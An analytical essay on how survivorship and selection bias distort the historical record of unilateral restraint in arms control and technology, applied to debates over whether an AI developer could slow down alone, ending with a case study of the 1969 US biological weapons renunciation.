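# Survivorship bias in the historical record of unilateral restraint

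## Unilateral restraint and the cases people cite

Unilateral restraint is a decision by one state or firm to forgo, delay or limit something it could pursue, such as a weapon, a technology or a market, while at least one active rival remains free to continue. In debates about artificial intelligence, people cite past cases to argue that a single AI developer or government could slow down without waiting for everyone else to agree. They say that some states and companies that held back alone came to no harm, or even led their rivals to do the same.

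This argument from precedent depends on three claims: that some actors really gave up something they wanted while a rival remained free to pursue it, that enough of them came out of it tolerably well, and that an AI developer's position is similar enough to theirs for their experience to apply. Advocates tend to support the first two claims with examples, but working out how restraint usually turns out also requires knowing how many times it was tried, and no register records that. The famous cases may be famous because they ended well, or because the actors gave up little.

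### What counts

In a treaty, each party gives something up because the others do. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who gathered several dozen candidate cases of technological restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. This is evidence about bargaining and doesn't show whether either side would have stopped alone. Treaties that some countries refuse to sign are harder to classify. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines (Thierer, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, 2023). A signatory that counts one of those countries as a rival has given up its mines without that rival doing the same, so it fits the definition of unilateral restraint.

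Bans imposed from outside are excluded for a different reason, which is that the restrained party did not choose them. The victors of the First World War limited German arms at Versailles, so Germany's partial compliance is not evidence that it was willing to hold back. The same is true of a company that obeys its regulator. The government may still be exercising unilateral restraint if other governments leave their own firms free, so whether a case counts depends on whose decision is being studied.

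Dropping a project because it does not work is not restraint, since the actor gives up nothing it expected to benefit from. Restraint depends on the value forgone, meaning the gain the actor expected at the time. A government that renounced a weapon may have expected much from it even if engineers later found it useless, or little from one that later proved useful. Motives make this standard hard to apply. Maas finds that some actors stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too costly or redundant, others because of bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic haggling, and a few out of real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion. Cost and risk together ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft.

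Some entries in his survey involve no decision to hold back. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. These cases are good evidence that useful technology can take a long time to be invented or adopted, but in neither did an actor see an advantage and decline it while a competitor was free to take it.

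The research group AI Impacts collects related cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, out of concern about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This category is narrower than unilateral restraint because it requires a large expected gain and a motive beyond the actor's own interest, but it is also wider because it does not require a rival. For example, a firm that stays out of a market for fear of lawsuits while its competitors enter has exercised unilateral restraint, but its motive is too self-interested to count as resisting temptation in this sense. A country that declines on ethical grounds to build a device that only it could build has resisted a temptation without exercising unilateral restraint, since it has no rival.

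### How a case can turn out

Four outcomes cover most of what happens next.

| Outcome | What happens after the actor holds back | What one must know to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocated | A rival answers with comparable restraint within a stated period | The length of the period, and what counts as comparable |
| Ignored | Rivals carry on as they would have done anyway | What the rivals would have done without the restraint |
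| Exploited | A rival uses the restraint to gain ground it would not otherwise have gained | The same, and whether the gain came from the restraint |
| Later reversed | The actor itself takes up again what it gave up | When it did so, and whether the rival's conduct was the reason |

Ignored and exploited restraint can look identical, because in both cases one side stops and the other side's arsenal or market share grows. They differ in what the rival would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe that, so historians have to argue for it from plans, budgets and testimony. A government that holds back to save money or to avoid doing something it considers wrong may get what it wanted even if its rival ignores it. An AI developer that slows down to reduce a danger to everyone is in a worse position, because the danger stays about as large if rivals go on creating it.

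The categories overlap because reversal describes the actor and the other three describe the rival, and a single case can pass through several in turn. A rival might ignore a moratorium for three years, match it in the fourth and see the first mover resume in the tenth. Researchers who scored that case after two, five and twelve years would each report a different result. Real cases are also hard to classify. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and an international ban followed, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme even after the ban made it illegal, according to The New York Review of Books.

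### Abraham Wald and the missing aircraft

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that remain visible, when visibility depends on how they fared. The standard illustration is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which answered technical questions for the American military during the Second World War. Around 1943 he wrote memoranda on estimating the vulnerability of aircraft when only the planes that returned could be inspected. In one worked example, 400 planes fly out and 380 return, 320 of them untouched. The other 60 have 102 hits, and judging from those planes alone, a hit would seem never to bring an aircraft down. Wald's calculation included the 20 missing planes. If enemy fire downed all of them and a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit, the shares of planes returning with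 one to five hits must satisfy 0.080/q + 0.050/q² + 0.010/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20, where 0.20 is the share of all planes that took any hit. The solution is about 0.85, so roughly one hit in seven was fatal. Another memorandum applied similar reasoning to the different parts of an aircraft. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, later recalled that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts where returning planes showed the most holes. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell evenly over the aircraft, so the parts with few holes on returning planes were those where hits were deadly. Popular versions add a good deal to this. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, went through the surviving papers and found that the memoranda contain no advice on what the military should do. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, established that Cameron Moll created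 the familiar picture of an aeroplane covered in red dots around 2005.

Wald had two advantages that someone studying restraint lacks. He knew how many planes had set out, so he knew how many were missing, and he had a defensible assumption about how the hits were distributed. There is no count of all the cases of restraint, and no obvious answer to how the missing ones turned out. A plane that failed to return had been lost, but a forgotten case of restraint may have ended badly or well. It could be a company that held back, lost its customers and closed, or a government that quietly shelved a weapon and never had cause to regret it. Survivorship bias could therefore make restraint look either better or worse than it was.

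Selection on the outcome is a wider problem than survivorship bias. It means choosing cases because of the result one wants to explain or measure, and it can happen even when the record is complete. An author who wants to show that restraint can work will look for cases where it worked. The method is sound for that purpose, since one real success refutes the claim that restraint never succeeds. It cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the author chose the cases for their success. An opponent who collects broken treaties makes the same mistake with failures. Drawing a new sample from the full list of cases corrects this problem, but it does not correct survivorship bias, because the list itself is missing cases.

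### Who uses the record, and for what

The modern form of the argument owes much to Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. He thought building shields against them was not viable, so he proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". He looked back with unease at the physicists of the Second World War, and he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, according to a press account put online by IATP, an American institute for agriculture and trade policy. But the United States took that decision alone, while Joy wanted a general relinquishment, with verification and strict codes of ethics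 among scientists. His example therefore supports the case for going first more directly than it supports his own proposal.

Within months, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment (Kurzweil, 2000). The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, go further in *The future of AI is already written*. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Simultaneous invention gives this view some support: Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Mechanize raises the halt to human cloning and the near-end of nuclear power in the United States as apparent counterexamples,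 and replies that bans "only delay the inevitable". Mechanize thereby accepts that bans can cause delay, which is what many people who want AI to slow down are asking for.

Maas and Katja Grace both wrote against this sense of inevitability. Maas argues that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would predict from rational self-interest and better than people at the time often expected. But he judges that the conditions that helped past unilateral restraint are all weaker or absent for AI: long development paths with uncertain payoffs and no profitable products along the way, a single institution's firm ownership of the technology, and public aversion.

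Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that most possible technologies never get built. Many are worthless. Others, she guesses, have substantial economic value but advance far more slowly than they could because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, gene drives and vaccines against strep A. The American drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, though she notes that these may simply not be useful. Progress can also stall when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly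 think.

Examples of stopped or delayed technologies are a reasonable reply to the claim that nobody can stop a technology. It hardly matters here whether a regulator, a treaty, a taboo or inattention stopped them. But the argument from precedent depends on cases in which one actor stopped while a rival could have continued, and the strep A ban and the penicillin delay are not obviously such cases. Human cloning comes closer. Grace notes that countries barely pursue it, although it might make them more competitive, and that they never explicitly agreed to abstain. If she is right, many states are each holding back while the others remain free to proceed.

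Sceptics cite different cases, mostly failures of arms control. Thierer argues that pauses in AI development are futile because many nations would never forgo a capability that their adversaries are advancing. He points to the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began secret work on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq also ignored the convention. He concedes, however, that agreements without enforcement can shape norms. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) concede less in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They cite German violations of the Versailles treaty, the poor Soviet record of compliance, and the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful limits between such adversaries are politically impossible. Their central argument is that American courts and institutions would make the United States keep an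 AI agreement, while China's ruling party would ensure that China did not. They recommend developing AI as fast as possible.

A broken treaty is not strictly a case of unilateral restraint, since the party that kept it believed the other side had stopped too. But cheating leaves the compliant state holding back alone without having chosen to, so what its rival gains is some guide to what a rival might gain from restraint that was unilateral from the start. The guide is imperfect because a state that knows it is acting alone can watch its rival and change course, while a deceived state does so too late. Dodge and Hochberg's selection of cases is also as lopsided as any on the other side of the debate, since they name no agreement that held.

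### Three questions about the record

The strength of the argument from precedent depends partly on whether people remember the successes of restraint more readily than its failures. If they do, the share of good outcomes among the well-known cases overstates the next actor's chances of success.

Even with a complete list of cases, there would be a second doubt about whether the things given up were worth much. A state that renounces a weapon it has no use for runs little risk, so the fact that it fared well is poor guidance for a company deciding whether to give up its main product.

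Maas suspects that the known cases of unilateral restraint are an undercount. If most of the missing cases went well and drew little attention, the familiar examples make restraint look worse than it is, and the sceptics are reasoning from a biased sample.

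## How cases reach the lists, and what that does to the success rate

There is no register of cases, so writers who argue from precedent rely on a handful of collections. Most of their compilers were studying other questions, such as why treaties hold or whether technology is inevitable. Anyone who calculates a success rate from one of these lists is partly measuring what made the compiler notice a case.

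### Technologies that somebody passed up

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is the loosest of the collections. It is a wiki page listing 17 cases in which someone seemed to have a large incentive to develop a technology and did not. The group investigated three of them, namely geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. For these it roughly estimated the value of what the actors gave up. It has not investigated the other 14. Eleven of those are plausible cases, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. In the remaining three, such as the "AI winters", when funding for AI research fell sharply, concern for other people may have played no part.

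Researchers at AI Impacts look for candidate cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work on related topics. They then choose a promising case and answer a standard set of questions about it. Brainstorming favors cases that come readily to mind, but the entry requirement matters more, because a case qualifies only if the actor held back. If scientists object to a technology and a company builds it anyway, the episode is left out, even though measuring how often objections work requires counting such episodes. Every entry is therefore a success in the sense that restraint took place, and the success rate is 100% by construction.

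The entries also vary widely in scope. One covers "various weapons", including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and land mines, in some countries at some times. It probably includes most of the examples of unilateral restraint that people cite in the debate about AI. Another covers dietary restrictions in most or all human cultures.

Maas's list is much longer, with about 160 candidates, many of which he says still need investigation. It includes delay and abandonment after development as well as deliberate restraint. As with AI Impacts, a technology is on the list because somebody did not build it, built it late, or gave it up.

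One part of Maas's survey does include a total number of cases. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he notes that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Historians can calculate the share abandoned because they know about the programmes that produced bombs as well as those that stopped. But that share doesn't show how the governments that stopped fared afterwards, or how many stopped alone rather than under pressure from an ally or as part of a bargain.

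### Treaties and tacit understandings

Collections of arms control agreements look like more promising sources because they include failures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) asked why arms control works in some cases and not others. Their appendix summarises 44 attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and gives a verdict on each. The verdicts are as follows.

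| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| Successful, or largely or generally so | 25 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 |
| Partly successful, or overtaken by technology | 4 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Excluding the three unknowns, 25 of 41 attempts succeeded, or 61%. Excluding the ten intermediate cases as well raises the rate to 25 of 31, or 81%. The rate also depends on what counts as one case. The Outer Space Treaty counts as two successes, one for keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and one for keeping weapons off the moon, while five agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2011, share one row and count as a single success. Verdicts on treaties still in force can also become outdated. New START lapsed in February 2026 without a successor, a little over three years after the table appeared.

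The 61%, however, comes almost entirely from agreements in which each side gave something up because the other did, not from unilateral restraint. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, and they label none of their 44 entries as unilateral. Two are orders by rulers to their own subjects: the Tokugawa shoguns' suppression of firearms in Japan, which lasted about 250 years, and Henry VIII's limits on gun ownership, which lasted about twenty.

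Three entries rest on tacit cooperation, with no signed text. Soldiers in the First World War stopped carrying saw-edged bayonets, and the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. The authors count all three as successes, though they add that the restraint on anti-satellite weapons is now under threat. We should expect a perfect score here whatever the real success rate. A failed treaty leaves behind a text with a date and a list of signatories, but when a tacit understanding never takes hold, two enemies go on using the weapon and a historian has nothing to enter in a table. Unilateral restraint usually lacks a signed text too, so its failures can go unrecorded in the same way.

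The neutron bomb is a doubtful success. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway 1998) places it among several American attempts of the 1970s that had little success. The Carter administration wanted to cancel the weapon and asked for a Soviet concession in some other field, since Moscow had no neutron bomb to give up. The Soviet Union proposed that both sides renounce neutron bombs. Washington rejected this as inadequate, but then did not carry out its plan to deploy the weapon in Germany. A compiler could defensibly record a failure because the bargaining failed, or a success because the weapon stayed out of Germany, and that choice affects the success rate.

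The largest systematic collection of agreements comes from Uppsala University in Sweden. A working group there released the first version of its database in June 2024 and an extended one a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The database now covers 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. It describes what each agreement contains and which states joined it, which is enough to answer some questions well. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40% of the agreements provide for no oversight. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no statistically significant relationship between states' failure to ratify treaties they had signed and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of rules for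 disputes or the number of parties.

Neither team measured success, and the database doesn't show it directly. Withdrawals, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* charts over time, are a poor substitute. The Soviet Union stayed in the biological weapons convention while breaking it, so counting withdrawals would score one of the worst violations in the history of arms control as compliance. The database may include a few unilateral commitments, since Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, restricted the data to bilateral and multilateral agreements and explicitly excluded unilateral ones, which would have been unnecessary if there were none.

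Even a complete list of agreements leaves out negotiations that collapsed. Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far, so researchers can calculate the share of proposals that became binding. A similar count for unilateral restraint would be hard to make, because a government that considers stopping alone and decides against it need not propose anything to anyone.

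### Going first and waiting for an answer

A smaller literature deals with unilateral moves directly. *U. S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (Rose 1988) compared six occasions on which the United States held back on testing, producing or deploying a weapon in the hope that the Soviet Union would do likewise. Some succeeded and some failed, and Rose used the contrast to test ideas about what helps, including how the two sides bargained and what the Soviet leadership stood to gain or lose by responding. A later article, *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (Rose 1992), also drew lessons from six cases.

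Rose's book is well suited to studying what favours reciprocation, because it includes both successes and failures. It is a poor source for a success rate, because a study that compares the two needs some of each, so the split among its cases need not match the split in history. The number of cases is also very small. If three of six had succeeded, and the six were a random sample of all such initiatives, the usual 95% confidence interval would still run from about 12% to 88%.

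From 1966 to 1979, under four presidents, the United States did not increase its number of long-range land- and submarine-based missiles. Rose did not count this as a unilateral initiative, and neither did Bunn and Holloway. They point out that the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each during those years and, as far as they know, neither invited nor wanted a Soviet response. Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass did count it, in a 1987 book, and argued that there was no reason to believe the Soviets responded positively to restraint in offensive weapons.

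Rose and the others who exclude this case seem to have the stronger argument, since a country that adds warheads while holding its missile count steady has given up little. But the dispute shows how an eligibility rule can produce what looks like a finding. Almost any restraint that went unanswered looks half-hearted afterwards, and a researcher who discards half-hearted cases after learning how they ended will unintentionally raise the success rate.

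Bunn and Holloway list what they consider the seven most important attempts at reciprocal restraint in the Cold War, plus two from its end. By their account, six of the seven drew at least some matching restraint for a time, and the exception was the troop cuts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made between 1953 and 1961. This record is less encouraging than it looks, because an attempt's importance depends partly on its success. Restraint over weapons in orbit, anti-missile systems and nuclear testing is important largely because treaties followed, while Bunn and Holloway give the disappointing attempts of the 1970s a paragraph between two numbered items. Some of the successes were also close to ordinary bargains. The United States took its missiles out of Turkey in 1963 under a secret, unwritten deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis, and Bunn and Holloway say the two sides had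 talked beforehand in most cases where cooperation resulted.

Writers also disagree about cases that appear on every list. Bunn and Holloway judge that the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 failed to produce long-term cooperation. The Arms Control Association's *Offense, Defense, and Unilateralism in Strategic Arms Control* treats the same moratorium as the start of a process that led, four decades later, to a comprehensive test ban treaty. The two accounts also differ on who went first. Bunn and Holloway write that the Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958 and the United States in November, whereas the Association says that President Eisenhower acted first and Khrushchev followed.

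The most recent study is *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It examines three initiatives that began with one side acting alone: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985, and the American and Soviet withdrawals of shorter-range nuclear weapons in 1991. Bidgood and Revill say that three American and Soviet examples limit how far anyone can generalise, and they offer hypotheses rather than a success rate. An annex goes beyond the superpowers' well-known initiatives, with short contributions on India and Pakistan and on a Russian missile moratorium that has since ended.

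### A catalogue of failures

The collections so far mostly lean towards restraint that worked, or at least happened. Michaela Dodge looked for the opposite in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. The paper sets out five fallacies that she believes have misled American negotiators for a century and illustrates them with cases, including the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 and the efforts to limit nuclear testing.

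Dodge discusses unilateral restraint under one of the fallacies, the belief that American weapons drive other countries' build-ups and that American restraint stops them. She says that the United States halted nuclear testing for decades, cut its forces and almost stopped modernising them, and that no adversary reciprocated. She also holds that the Soviet Union took advantage of American restraint on missile defence to expand its stock of warheads, which would be exploited restraint in the terms used earlier. Keith Payne, who wrote the foreword, says American arms control has a "near consistent record of failure".

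If Dodge chose her cases to illustrate fallacies, they would show a nearly consistent record of failure whether or not arms control usually works. The AI Impacts list has the same weakness in the opposite direction. But selection does not fully explain why Dodge and the optimists disagree, because they share some cases. Scharre and Lamberth rate the limits on nuclear testing as generally successful and the 1972 treaty on missile defences as successful during the Cold War. They ask whether an agreement restrained what states did, while Dodge asks whether it left the United States weaker relative to its adversaries, and the same treaty can do both.

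The table sets the collections side by side.

| Collection | Size | Unilateral cases | Rate it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 17 entries, 3 investigated | Some, though many lack a clear rival | None, since only restraint qualifies |
| Maas | About 160 candidates | Some, mixed with delays and treaties | Share of nuclear programmes abandoned |
| Scharre and Lamberth | 44 attempts | None labelled so; 3 tacit | 61% of arms control attempts with a known result |
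| Alva Myrdal Centre | 128 agreements | Possibly a few | Shares with oversight or ratification, but not success |
| Rose | 6 initiatives | All | A split among six selected cases |
| Bunn and Holloway | 7 attempts, plus 2 later | All, on a definition that admits conditional offers | Six of seven among the "most important" |
| Bidgood and Revill | 3 initiatives | All | None |
| Dodge | Cases for five fallacies | Some | None, since the cases illustrate failure |

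Only the collections about treaties have enough successes and failures to give a meaningful percentage. Those about unilateral restraint are tiny or contain only one outcome. Pooling the collections would not help, because their compilers define success differently. AI Impacts and Maas count restraint as a success if it happened at all, while Rose judges it by whether the Soviet Union responded. An AI developer thinking of slowing down would want to know how the actor that held back fared, and none of the compilers scored that consistently.

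### From the listed rate to the true rate

How far selection distorts a success rate is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let p be the true share of successes among all real cases. Let s1 be the inclusion probability for successes, meaning the chance that a real success ends up on the list, and s0 the inclusion probability for failures. Then

listed rate = p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0)

The numerator is the share of all cases that succeeded and reached the list. The denominator is that share plus the share that failed but still reached the list.

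Suppose 100 states or firms have held back alone and 30 of them came out well, a success rate of 30%. Successes make good stories, so 60% of them reach the list, against 10% of the failures. The list then has 18 successes and 7 failures, and a reader who relies on it will conclude that restraint works 72% of the time. Even if every case on the list is accurate and carefully researched, that rate is wrong because the list leaves out 63 of the 70 failures but only 12 of the 30 successes.

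A longer list does not reduce this bias. If the inclusion probabilities were 6% and 1% instead of 60% and 10%, the list would be a tenth as long, but the expected success rate would still be 72%, because only the ratio between the two probabilities affects it. A list of 160 cases is as biased as one of 17 if its compiler found the extra cases in the same way.

Running the calculation backwards is easiest with odds, the number of successes for each failure. Dividing the listed successes by the listed failures gives p·s1 / ((1 − p)·s0), and therefore

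true odds = listed odds × s0/s1

In the example, the listed odds of success are 18 to 7. Successes were six times as likely as failures to reach the list, so dividing the odds by six gives 3 to 7, which is the 30% success rate that the example started from.

The bias can also run the other way. If historians write more about disasters than about quiet successes, the list might include only 10% of successes but 40% of failures. With 100 cases and the same true success rate of 30%, the list would have 3 successes and 28 failures, a success rate of about 10%. An author working from that list would conclude that restraint is futile, although the same history led another author to recommend it.

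A percentage means little without some idea of the ratio. Scharre and Lamberth's collection has 25 successes and 16 other known results. Under the formula, the true share of successes among all attempts could be any of the following, depending on the ratio.

| How likely a success is to be listed, compared with a failure | True success rate implied by 25 to 16 |
|---|---|
| Six times as likely | 21% |
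| Three times as likely | 34% |
| Equally likely | 61% |
| Half as likely | 76% |
| A quarter as likely | 86% |

For modern treaties the middle row is a reasonable guess, since a signed text survives whether or not the parties keep to it. It is a less reasonable guess for ancient and tacit restraint, and for nearly all unilateral restraint. A government that pauses a programme for two years, gets no answer and resumes may leave only a dip in a budget, while one whose pause leads to a treaty gets into the textbooks. That would put unilateral restraint in the upper rows. Restraint that a rival visibly exploited would push it towards the lower rows, as would restraint that worked so quietly that nobody wrote about it, which Maas suspects is common.

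The formula assumes that the compiler scored each case correctly, so it cannot show whether the neutron bomb was a success. It also treats each inclusion probability as an average. A single ratio, if it is the right average, still gives the right overall rate even if American cases are easier to find than Chinese ones and also turn out differently. But in that case, a researcher who estimated the ratio from American archives alone would get it wrong.

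### What a list of successes can show

When a list admits no failures, s0 is zero and the formula gives a listed rate of 100% for any value of p above zero. True rates of 2% and 98% produce lists that differ only in length. Inverting the formula therefore can't recover the true rate, and neither can studying the individual cases more carefully.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes made a related point about causes in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars often study a striking outcome by looking for what the countries where it happened have in common. For example, writers who looked at fast-growing countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil saw governments that repressed trade unions, and some inferred that repression helped growth. Geddes looked at developing countries more generally and found little sign of a link. Plenty of slow-growing countries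 had repressed their unions too, which nobody could have discovered by studying the fast growers alone.

The same problem arises when someone looks for the conditions of restraint in a list of technologies that were never built. Two of the conditions that Maas credits with helping past restraint, a single owner and a long development without profits, are plausible. But the American government built the atomic bomb even though the project met both conditions in 1942, when the government controlled it and had no product to sell before the end. To find out whether these conditions matter, one would have to compare abandoned projects with completed ones.

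A list of successes can still prove that something is possible, since that takes only one sound case. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would bring home thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and in October Mikhail Gorbachev announced withdrawals in return. Whatever happened later, that episode shows that an adversary sometimes reciprocates. Dodge's failures likewise disprove the claim that adversaries always do.

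A success can also reveal a mechanism, if the record is detailed enough to show why each side acted as it did. Reconnaissance satellites are an example. The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960, but it could not seriously object to American satellites passing over its territory, because it had put the first satellite into orbit over other countries in 1957. According to Bunn and Holloway, American officials told Congress and the press that the United States had no intention of destroying Soviet satellites. Neither side attacked the other's satellites, and a treaty later protected the arrangement. The case suggests that restraint can hold without an agreement when each side has the same thing to lose. Researchers can look for that condition elsewhere, but a single case cannot show how often restraint holds under it.

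Comparisons between groups of cases are more robust than success rates, provided that a collection includes failures. Suppose a researcher has 24 unilateral initiatives. In 12 of them the two sides talked privately first, and the rival reciprocated in 8. In the other 12 they did not, and the rival reciprocated in 4. The odds of reciprocation are 8 to 4 with talks and 4 to 8 without, so they are four times as high with talks. Suppose also that successes were six times as likely as failures to be listed. The true rates would be much lower, 25% with talks and about 8% without, but the odds would still differ by a factor of four, because the same correction applies to both groups and cancels out. Epidemiologists use this when they compare patients with healthy people without knowing how common a disease is.

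The cancellation works only if selection is equally strong in both groups, and with private talks it probably is not. Newspapers report a public offer even when the rival rejects it, but a rejected private approach may leave no trace outside a closed archive, so the private approaches that historians know about are disproportionately the ones that worked. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss an initiative privately with the other side before announcing it, so that it is less likely to be dismissed as propaganda. The advice is sensible on its merits, but a historical comparison would tend to support it even if private talks made no difference.

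## Three arms initiatives whose verdict depends on the scoring

The three American and Soviet initiatives that Bidgood and Revill studied for UNIDIR are hard to score, even though they are unusually well documented and much of the paperwork is public. Each looks like a success or a failure depending on the year it is judged and on whether the measure is what the rival signed, what the rival did, or how the side that held back fared.

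### The American renunciation of biological weapons

By 1969, after 25 years of development, the US biological weapons program had "finally reached fruition", according to *Biological warfare*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. After extensive trials on land and at sea, the Army was convinced it could mount a large-scale attack. But it had only small stocks of agents and delivery systems, many officers disliked the weapons, and nuclear weapons could threaten mass destruction more reliably. The government also faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, testing the nerve agent VX in the open air and dumping chemical weapons at sea. One petition from scientists carried 5,000 signatures.

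In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered several agencies to review US policy on chemical and biological weapons. The President's Science Advisory Committee reported that pathogens acted slowly, stored poorly and had unpredictable effects, so they had little use on the battlefield. It recommended that the United States stop producing them and continue only defensive work. After considerable disagreement, the National Security Council reached a similar view in November. It judged the "military retaliatory value" of biological weapons to be "not great", and it kept chemical weapons, which it considered a more important deterrent. On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate, and in February 1970 he added toxins.

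Nothing at the time indicated that a treaty would follow. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, but the Soviet Union insisted that the same agreement cover chemical weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that Moscow might give way, and by March 1971 the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft. The two governments released identical texts in August 1971, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. Meanwhile, the United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted laboratory. Someone scoring the case in 1972 would have called it the best kind of reciprocated restraint, in which one side went first and the other accepted a permanent ban within three years.

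At about the same time, the Soviet leadership was launching a far larger programme. Its existing programme dated from about 1928 and used germs found in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to start a new one, based on genetic engineering, between 1969 and 1971. Secret decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985 directed the work. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, also in Issues in Science and Technology, the new programme occupied five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, and it employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Western governments learned the programme's full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and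 ordered it to stop.

There is only weak evidence that Moscow expanded its programme because it saw an opportunity in American disarmament. In August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement, a top secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match what Moscow took to be an extensive American programme in chemical and biological warfare. The decree achieved little on the biological side. One of the Soviet biological programme's scientists later said that the programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it.

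Zilinskas attributes the revival mainly to two men, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet genetics then lagged far behind the West, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress it for decades. Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to offer the leadership a weapon, and he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to propose one. Smirnov, who had long overseen the older programme, argued for it within the General Staff. Neither man's case depended on the United States having stopped. Ovchinnikov probably warned that the Pentagon would soon use genetic engineering to create new pathogens, which would have been easier to believe if the American programme had still been running.

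Many people in the Soviet programme thought the American one was still running. At compulsory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were continuing. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, suspect that American intelligence encouraged this belief. The Bangor Daily News, in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), reports their finding that American operatives spread false stories of a secret programme after 1969, and that Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production as a result. If so, part of the Soviet build-up was a response to American weapons that did not exist, not a deliberate attempt to exploit American restraint.

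Some Soviet officials probably did know that the American withdrawal was real. Zilinskas is confident that the heads of the intelligence services had seen evidence of it, whatever they told their subordinates, but the Soviet documents that could show how they used that evidence are still classified. Present evidence shows only that the renunciation preceded the decision to build the new programme, not that it prompted it. The renunciation did let the Soviet Union gain a lead, because the United States had no counterpart to whatever Soviet laboratories produced after 1972. The convention also helped, because it let Moscow appear compliant and had no inspections that might have exposed the programme.

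The value of the lead is harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service report *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* credits the programme with antibiotic-resistant pathogens and "sophisticated delivery systems", but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the programme never perfected missile warheads to carry them. The Soviet Union did not use the weapons in the Cold War, and the people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were its own citizens.

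### The Soviet pause in nuclear testing

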